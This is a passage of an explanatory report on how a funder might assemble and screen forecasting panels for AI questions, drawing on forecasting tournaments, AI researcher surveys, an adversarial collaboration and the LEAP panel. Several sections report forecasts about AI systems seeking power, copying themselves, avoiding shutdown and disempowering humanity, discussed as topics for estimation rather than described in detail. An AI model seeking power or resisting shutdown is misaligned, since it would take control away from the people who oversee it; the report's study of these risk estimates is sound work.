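By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering within their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily explain. If scores follow a bell curve, this is the difference between an average participant and one who beats 57% of the others. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, at about the third percentile.

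Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, though, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

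The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four questions. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth question was about an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. An AI system did so in July 2025.

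| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were also poor. If each outcome is scored as a yes-or-no event that happened, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

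Four closely related questions are weak evidence that a panel on AI should consist of experts. Language models improved faster than most people expected after 2022, and that one surprise could have raised all four results. If neither group knew more than the other, the experts would still do better on all four by luck once in 16 times if the questions were independent, and half the time if all four depended on the same surprise. The real figure is between these, probably nearer to a half.

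The climate questions suggest another reason for caution, because on two of them the experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters and further from the truth. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts' better results on AI may partly reflect the same optimism, since AI was advancing quickly. If an engineer expects verification methods to be ready by 2028, that optimism might make the forecast accurate or too early, depending on how fast the field moves.

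### Short-run accuracy and long-run estimates

The tournament gives little support for picking the individuals with the best records, instead of choosing between groups, to forecast long-run questions. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

If the foundation had ranked the participants by accuracy and kept only the top quarter, their median estimate of the risk from AI would have been about the same as the bottom quarter's. The foundation would have lost most of its panel and still not known whether to believe the worried participants or the calm ones. The result also makes it harder to dismiss either side as bad forecasters.

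It doesn't prove that short-run and long-run skill are unrelated. Nobody knows the true risk by 2100, so the institute could only compare accuracy with beliefs. Good short-run forecasters might cluster more tightly around the truth and still have the same median as everyone else. And 38 questions give a rough measure of skill, which hides weak relationships. If r is the real correlation between skill and beliefs, and the reliability of the accuracy scores (the share of their variation that reflects skill rather than luck) is R, the correlation that researchers can expect to see is

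r_observed = r × √R

If the real correlation were 0.25 and the reliability were 0.3 (both invented figures), the observed correlation would be about 0.14. That would be too small to distinguish from chance even with all 169 participants, since the threshold is about 0.15. But a real correlation of 0.25 would not help the foundation much anyway, because differences in skill would account for only about 6% of the variation in people's estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

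Feedback on these risks arrives slowly, and nobody has found dependable short-run substitutes for the long-run outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned of this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a few months before the tournament began. One candidate substitute is skill at predicting what other people will forecast. Participants who were good at this gave lower estimates of every risk, but no one yet knows whether their estimates were also more accurate. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

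For a two-year question like the foundation's, forecasting records can still help an organiser screen out people who forecast as badly as the general public did. They are a poor way to rank the remaining candidates, especially if the records come from forecasts on other subjects.

### Recognising strategic skill

Funders mostly find generalist strategic thinkers by reputation, which in AI often comes from technical research. Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), argued in 2025 that research skill is weak evidence of strategic skill. He thinks people trust his answers too much when they ask him after talks whether interpretability will help make AI safe, and whether any of it matters if some laboratories don't take safety seriously.

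His main reason is that researchers get less feedback on strategy than on technical work. An interpretability researcher with a mistaken idea about a network can often discover the mistake by running an experiment, but someone with a mistaken idea about how governments will treat powerful AI may hold it for years because nothing happens that would refute it. Nanda thinks some researchers do well when they are constantly corrected, but form bad opinions about strategy and never revise them. His argument is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's view that skilled intuition requires prompt feedback, but it is a practitioner's opinion, and he offers no measurements.

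Nanda thinks research experience is still relevant. A strategist needs to know enough about the technology to notice when she is talking nonsense, or to have experts close by who will tell her. Years of thinking about the problem also help, although people's opinions largely reflect those of the people around them. Groundbreaking research is better evidence of strategic judgment than competent research, especially from someone who has done it more than once. But it mainly shows that a person can pursue an ambitious goal, not that they know which goals will matter when AGI arrives.

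He also considers experienced researchers a good source on what their field believes. The foundation can therefore ask them what their colleagues think. For example, an engineer can report whether her colleagues expect to be able to detect hidden training runs by 2028, and whether they disagree with one another. Her opinion on whether two chief executives will sign an agreement deserves no special weight.

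If research is weak evidence of strategic skill, an organiser needs a better sign. Someone who works on AI policy suggested in a reply to Nanda that people with this skill have often influenced policy, such as US export controls, or noticed that something important was missing from AI governance or safety years before it became relevant.

Influence over policy is hard to interpret, since plenty of influential politicians have been incompetent in other respects. The policy worker agreed that politicians succeed mainly for other reasons, but thought influence was a more useful sign for their advisers. Noticing something early is better evidence because it is a kind of successful forecast, although it can't be given a Brier score if the candidate didn't state a probability. It is also easy to exaggerate in hindsight. Suppose one candidate published two warnings about AI in 2021, of which one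 came true, and another published 30, of which two came true. The second can mention more successes, but only one in 15 of their warnings came true. An organiser should therefore ask for everything a candidate published on AI strategy in a given year.

Another reply to Nanda was that audiences are responding to status, not confusing research with strategy. Strategic skill is hard to measure, but status is easy to recognise, and people want an insider's view or a connection to somebody important. Funders are probably influenced by status too. One precaution is to ask each candidate for two pages on how rival laboratories would respond to a proposed limit, and have staff grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Staff would then be judging the argument rather than the author's reputation, though good grades might not predict good forecasts.

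### A panel for each part of the question

Individual participants in the tournament couldn't beat trend extrapolation, which gives the foundation another reason to start capability forecasts from a trend where there is one. Engineers who work on the method can then suggest what might break the trend. Experts had a slight edge on the four AI outcomes, but superforecasters are still worth including because the climate results show how far enthusiasm for a technology can mislead the people who know it best.

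Superforecasters are a reasonable source of probabilities on questions about reaction, because they earned their records on short-run political questions. Generalist strategic thinkers can contribute most before anyone gives a number, by describing how a limit might come about and who could block it. If the diplomat points out that a company might accept inspections to win a government contract, the superforecasters can estimate how likely that is. The competition lawyer should get a narrower question, such as whether current law would allow two rivals to agree on a limit.

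To judge consequences, the foundation needs people who have worked on inspection regimes and generalists who can say how an AI agreement might differ from earlier ones. Neither group has a record of scored forecasts on this kind of question. The foundation should keep the two groups' answers separate so that it can see how much its conclusions depend on which group it believes.

The case for a mixed panel rests mainly on the way errors combine. In the tournament, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the largest difference between groups was 0.18. Whom the foundation invites may therefore matter less than whether it invites enough people who make different mistakes. Suppose every panellist's error has a variance (the average squared size of the error) of 1, and the errors of any two panellists from the same group have a correlation of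 ρ. The average of n forecasts from that group then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If ρ is 0.6, 12 superforecasters have an error variance of 0.63, and doubling their number reduces it only to 0.62. If the foundation instead invites six superforecasters and six experts, and the correlation between members of different groups is 0.2, the variance falls to 0.43. These correlations are invented, and 0.2 is probably too low, because both groups made similar errors in the tournament, underestimating AI and overestimating climate technology. If the correlation between the groups is 0.5, the variance is 0.58, and mixing helps only a little. The calculation also assumes that the groups are about equally accurate, which was true of the tournament overall but not of its AI questions.

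A mixed panel has to start with more people than it needs because some will drop out. At the tournament's dropout rates, the foundation would have to recruit about 12 experts and seven or eight superforecasters to finish with six of each. A panel that takes an afternoon instead of four months should lose fewer people, but experts will probably still drop out at a higher rate than superforecasters.

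Karger advised people who use the tournament's forecasts to check whether their decision changes when they switch from one group's numbers to the other's. Suppose the foundation keeps its 20% threshold for funding verification research. If the superforecasters' median is 8% and the experts' is 14%, it should not make the grant, whichever group it trusts. If the experts' median is instead 30%, the decision depends on which group is right, and neither group's record can settle that. The foundation would then have another reason to split the grant.

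## Checking whether panellists have already worked on the question

The economist on the foundation's panel forecast 40% a minute after reading the question. An organiser who gives her answer little weight is assuming that capable generalists are informative on a strategic question mainly after they have worked on it. If this is right, the foundation should judge candidates more by what they have been working on and less by how impressive they are.

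Parts of the claim are easy to test. People who have never worked on a question should change their answers more than people who have when someone rewords it or gives them a persuasive talk. Steadier answers would mean little unless the people who had worked on the questions also made forecasts that scored better once the questions resolved. The claim would be wrong if working on a question made no difference to accuracy, or if it only moved people towards the opinions of whoever wrote the material they read.

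Few accuracy scores bear on this. Over 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists but specialists in borders did not, and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were no more accurate than superforecasters on questions in their own fields. But these results concern knowledge of a subject, not earlier work on a specific question. A border specialist who spent a minute on each country may never have considered whether one particular border would move. The evidence from the field of AI is more directly relevant, but it mostly concerns whether answers are steady and whether people agree, not whether the answers are right.

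### Answers made up on the spot

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

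The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. These are the years in which the average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the median answers. The 69-year gap was smaller than the gaps of 77 and 104 years in the earlier surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the answers about occupations and those about tasks. Before giving their dates, the people asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

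Another comparison in the survey is cleaner because the question stayed the same. The researchers asked a random half of the respondents for the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities. For machines doing every task, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents supplied the dates and 34 years away when they supplied the probabilities.

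Wording also affected estimates of risk. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Among a separate group asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", the median was 10%, although loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause this. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they saw examples of the odds of rare events.

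In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander argues that many of the experts made up their answers as they went along. Someone who builds vision software may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms, so a small change of wording can produce a different opinion. He suspects that such people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. In 2022, the experts expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top professionals in 2019. They also expected AI to need between four and ten years to manage five other tasks, but judges ruled that ChatGPT, released three months later, could do all five.

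People may also make mistakes like the one about poker because they thought hard about AI once and then stopped following it. A better test would compare how much the wording changes the answers of people who had thought about the question a lot with how much it changes the answers of people who had hardly thought about it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, includes a question on how much respondents had thought about when human-level AI would arrive, so AI Impacts has data for such a test. Grace and colleagues add that respondents who had thought more about AI risks seem to give higher probabilities, but those respondents might still be just as sensitive to wording.

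An unprepared person's answer can also change after an hour of argument. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the subject.

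| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates. Newcomers probably moved most because the arguments were new to them. That is a good reason to change one's mind, but it also means that their original estimates left those arguments out, as the economist's 40% leaves out what she has yet to learn about verification. Newcomers' confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, so an organiser can't rely on confidence to identify people who have already worked on the question. The study had no control group, the speaker was one of its two authors, and only two of the experts changed their answers.

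### Familiarity with the arguments

Many AI researchers are unfamiliar with ideas on which the debate about AI risk depends. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their main goal is. For "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, the figures were 58% and 23%.

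The people who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The relationship is weak, though. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry may also cause the familiarity, since people who already fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. About 90% of the people Field contacted did not take part, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship programme. The most concerned participants knew slightly less than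 the others about ordinary machine learning, so a better understanding of AI doesn't by itself explain the pattern.

Field also ran an experiment that randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the news article. However, reading for under five minutes is very little work, and only 87 people reached that stage.

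### Forecasters who studied the same report

Superforecasters have also studied AI risk in more depth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a long report on whether AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic position. He divided his argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the overall risk.

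Twenty-one superforecasters who had reviewed the report gave probabilities for its premises in September 2022, each working alone. One left one premise blank. The organisers classed ten of the 21 as AI experts. The table shows each group's median, calculated from the individual forecasts.

| Premise | AI experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 75% | 60% |
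| People have strong incentives to build them | 90% | 82% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 65% | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause enormous damage | 14% | 40% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment on this scale is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Overall risk | 0.15% | about 0.3% |

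Everyone had studied the same argument, so the groups had done roughly the same work on the question but differed in their knowledge of AI. That knowledge made little difference to the overall estimate, and the AI experts still disagreed with each other, with forecasts from effectively zero to 15%. The AI experts were more pessimistic than the others about building safe systems but much less inclined to expect enormous damage. The groups differed most over whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which is partly a question about values. With so few people in each group, two or three unusual answers could have changed any of these medians.

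At least one of the experts seems to have misunderstood how the premises fit together, which suggests that even careful readers can give inconsistent probabilities. This expert put the overall risk at 5%, but their six answers multiply to about 0.007%.

The superforecasters then discussed the report as a team, others joined them, and by May 2023 the median forecast had risen to 1%. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on public platforms, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings. Most of its members had read the report, though some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. In 2022, 11 of them gave a combined estimate of 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe happened first. Individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

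Samotsvety's estimate covers 30 more years than the superforecasters', but this can't fully explain the difference. One of Samotsvety's founders recalled that when the group discussed the report, nearly all of them gave at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by 2070. So two groups of skilled generalists worked on the same argument and reached estimates that differed by at least a factor of five.

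Some of the difference may come from who joined Samotsvety. The founder separately combined the estimates of the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined, and got 14% instead of 25%. These five gave transformative AI by 2100 a slightly higher probability than the whole group did (86% against 81%), so the lower figure doesn't reflect doubts about the technology. But 14% is far above the superforecasters' 1%, and five people are too few to show how much of the remaining difference is due to selection.

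### Eighty hours of argument

If working on a question led people to the right answer, two groups who worked on it for long enough should end up with similar answers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed worked together in April and May 2023 to find out why. The 11 participants who were sceptical about AI risk were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 who were concerned about it were all domain experts, whom the researchers found through staff at Open Philanthropy and other people in effective altruism.

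Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over the course of the project, the concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The gap shrank by about a fifth, but many participants did not attribute their changes to anything they had heard during the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

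The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many cases in which a more intelligent species has driven others to extinction, and they were more willing to trust long theoretical arguments.

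The researchers asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects mattered less. The concerned group's other top cruxes were mostly about AI safety research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds.

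People rarely abandon their position in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports scholars' experiences of adversarial collaborations. When asked whether the work had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, about 34% described a change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The AI project is strong evidence that working on a question doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The groups' final medians differ by a factor of more than 160, so at least one group is badly wrong despite all those hours of work. But by the end, the participants could identify where they disagreed and what would change their minds. The foundation can learn more from this than from the economist's 40%, even if it doesn't know whose forecast to believe.

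### Separating work from selection

People who spend years studying AI risk were often worried about it to begin with. Others may read about it for a weekend, find the arguments weak, and decide not to make a career of it. So if researchers compare people who have worked on the question with people who haven't, they can't tell how much of the difference in estimates comes from the work. Kestin and Soares found that familiarity with the subject did not predict people's estimates before the talk, which seems to count against this kind of self-selection. But the whole audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the least interested people had stayed away.

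An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers would recruit generalists who had never worked on either of two strategic questions, such as limits on AI training and the future of nuclear arms control. Everyone would forecast both and say which they would rather study. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to study one of the questions for 20 hours, using material from all sides. Afterwards, everyone would forecast both questions again, each in two wordings, along with 30 related questions that resolve within a year.

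The first round of forecasts would measure selection, by comparing people who wanted the AI question with people who wanted the other one. The effect of the work would appear among people who wanted the same question but drew different ones in the lottery. Suppose their average forecasts for a verified limit came out like this (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After work on AI limits | After work on arms control |
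|---|---|---|---|
| People who wanted the AI question | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| People who wanted arms control | 14% | 11% | 14% |

An ordinary survey would mostly reach people who had worked on the question they preferred. Comparing their forecasts, 27% and 14%, would suggest that studying AI limits raises forecasts by 13 percentage points. In fact, the work lowered forecasts by 3 points, and people's original preferences accounted for a 16-point difference in the opposite direction.

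The 30 related questions would then show whether the work had improved accuracy. This part needs a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. If Brier scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.05, and an improvement of 0.02 would be worth knowing about, each group needs 100 people. At 20 hours each, that makes 4,000 hours of work. A foundation wouldn't pay for this to settle one grant, but a large funder that convenes panels every year might.

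### Screening candidates in half an hour

Without such a study, the foundation can check whether candidates have worked on its question, as long as it doesn't treat that work as proof of accuracy. A phone call of about half an hour is enough.

Staff should ask a candidate what the answer depends on before asking for a probability, because a candidate who has already committed to a number may look for reasons that fit it. Fluent generalists can talk about rivalry and political will on almost any subject, so staff should listen for points specific to this question, such as what an inspector would measure or whether a company that obeys a law has "accepted" a limit.

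Staff should then ask for the same quantity in two forms, with other conversation in between. AI Impacts' two formats work well for this. Staff can ask for the chance of a verified limit by the end of 2028, and 15 minutes later ask for the year by which the chance reaches 25%. They are looking for answers that cannot both be true, so small differences don't matter. Carlsmith, who had written a report on the risk, wrote that his central estimate of it varied between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

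Next, the candidate should give the best case against her own forecast and say how much she would change her forecast if that case were right. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration could explain their opponents' views, so it is reasonable to expect the same of someone who has worked on the question. A candidate who can offer only a weak opposing case has probably read only one side's arguments.

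Finally, staff should record when the candidate last worked on the question, what she did and for how long. They should also ask how she would have answered it before she started. People's memories of their old opinions are unreliable, but her reply gives some idea of whether the work changed her mind or she took up the subject because of what she already believed. Asking in general how familiar she is with AI policy would be much less useful, because the economist could truthfully say that she knows a neighbouring field very well.

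The table shows how the economist might answer, alongside an invented historian of arms control who has worked on the question. Both forecast 40%.

| Staff ask for | Weak answer (economist) | Strong answer (historian) |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations | "It depends on political will and on whether the companies trust each other." | "Laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so an inspector has no common measure yet. Two rivals also need to know that an agreement is legal. But one bad accident could solve several of these problems at once." |
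| The same quantity in two forms | 40% by the end of 2028; later, a 25% chance by 2031 | 40% by the end of 2028; later, a 25% chance by early 2028 |
| The best opposing case | "Companies might decide that they don't want to." | "Companies have only accepted delays that they control themselves. If that continues after the next serious accident, I would go down to 15%." |
| Last work on the question | "I follow the news." | "Four days in October, comparing nuclear inspections with proposals for AI. Before that I would have said 10%. I haven't looked at Anthropic's delay of 30 November." |

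The economist's two forecasts contradict each other, since the event can't be more likely to happen by 2028 (40%) than by 2031 (25%). The historian's are consistent, and staff can see from her last answer what she needs to read before the panel meets. She may still be wrong. Her forecast rose from 10% to 40% after four days of reading about the history of inspections, and perhaps she read too much about the ones that succeeded.

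Staff should not mark candidates on the probability itself, or they will end up with a panel that agrees with them. They should not turn the economist away either. The panel needs her knowledge of competition policy, so they could pay her to spend a few days working on verification and then repeat the call. They should also look for people who studied the question and were unimpressed, because a screen for prior work will otherwise favour enthusiasts. They could start with published critics of training limits.

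No study seems to have tested whether people who pass a screen like this make better forecasts. The foundation can collect a little evidence by keeping everyone's answers and asking everyone, including the people who did badly, a dozen related questions that resolve in 2027.

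## Telling when a forecast about AI has gone out of date

The age of a forecast is a poor guide to whether it is out of date. The specialists who forecast nuclear proliferation distinguished events that happened from those that didn't almost as well over 25 years as over five, whereas news made some forecasts about AI out of date in less than three weeks. The screening call tells the foundation when each panellist last worked on the question, which was October for the historian and the spring for the former diplomat, but those dates are weak evidence of whose forecast is out of date.

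Staff can bring the diplomat up to date and ask whether he would change his 40%. Readers of an old survey can't do that and need other ways to recognise an outdated forecast. One source of evidence is a panel whose members have answered the same question twice.

### The same question, nine months apart

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to run for three years. Its experts are computer scientists, people who work in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. It also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights the public's answers to represent the US population. Not everyone answers every set of questions; 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second set, according to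 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

The institute aims to send out a new set of questions, or wave, every month. The waves began in the summer of 2025, and the ninth closed on 10 June 2026. Topics have included robotics, security, the economy and when AI systems will out-forecast superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected to the summary of the answers on that last topic. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, and they disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. The average could therefore move if different experts replied in different months, even if nobody had changed their mind.

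The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, avoided this problem by repeating a question from the first wave and comparing the answers of people who had responded both times. The question used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Panellists estimated the probability that AI would reach each level by 2040. The table shows the average level each group expected, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

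| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did, roughly halving the gap between the two groups. In 2025, they most often rated "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome, but by 2026 they had switched to "technology of the century".

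These averages hide larger individual changes. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Some of this is probably day-to-day noise. Two answers nine months apart can't separate noise from a response to news. An organiser can estimate the noise by asking some panellists again after a quiet fortnight. If changes over a fortnight have a standard deviation of s₁ and changes over nine months have a standard deviation of s₂, the part that noise doesn't explain is about

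√(s₂² − s₁²)

With invented figures of 6 and 10 percentage points, this comes to 8 points.

Nobody can score the question until 2040, so the repeated answers show how far people changed their minds, but not whether they changed them enough. Near-term questions give a better idea of that.

### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, the testing organisation, publishes time horizons for software tasks. When LEAP's eighth survey wave opened, the best result at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. By the end of 2026, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and while it was still running, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of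 Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and covered 1.6 of the 1.9 hours of growth that the experts expected.

The starting figure may have been out of date too. Todd (2026), a writer on AI who sits on the panel, says in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached three hours in April. He doesn't explain why he dates this before METR's announcement. If he is right, some panellists were forecasting a level that a model had already reached.

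The experts' longer-range answers were also hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December means a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of reaching eight hours. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes about 1.2 doublings (log₂(8/3.4)). Over the four years from the end of 2026, that is one doubling every 39 months. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies one about every 20 months.

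The experts may have expected a real slowdown, and the medians of two questions don't necessarily describe any one person's views. But if a single panellist's answers show this pattern, the organiser should ask why growth would slow so sharply just after the next deadline. The panellist may have updated the forecast that was in the news and left the distant one unchanged.

In a survey between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert on the panel forecast that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

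A commenter pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, so its success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. Even the low end of this wide range is just above the experts' 14%. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025.

His own forecasts on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, were also too low, even though he was more optimistic than most of the panel. After joining the panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI systems would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

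A forecast can be out of date on the day an expert makes it. In a biosecurity study of July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts, most of whom had doctorates. The median expert put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models acquired certain capabilities. The experts expected one of these capabilities to be years away, but models reportedly had it already. If so, by the experts' own estimates, the risk was closer to 1.5%. They specialized in biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the fact they had missed was about AI. The foundation's competition lawyer could easily make the same mistake about verification.

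The conditional figure was still usable, though. A forecast of what will happen if AI advances quickly doesn't go stale merely because people learn how fast AI is advancing. In the panel's ninth wave, the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 if progress up to 2030 was slow, and 5% if it was rapid. (A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.) Suppose someone accepts those figures, treats slow and rapid as the only possibilities, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Their overall forecast is

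0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%

If news then persuades them that rapid progress has a 50% chance, the overall forecast becomes 3%, and they have to reconsider only one of the three inputs. The foundation can use the diplomat's answers in the same way if it asked him in the spring how likely companies would be to accept a limit with a working verification method, and how likely without one. An engineer can then supply a current probability that the method will work.

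### Forecasts that held up, and one that ran ahead

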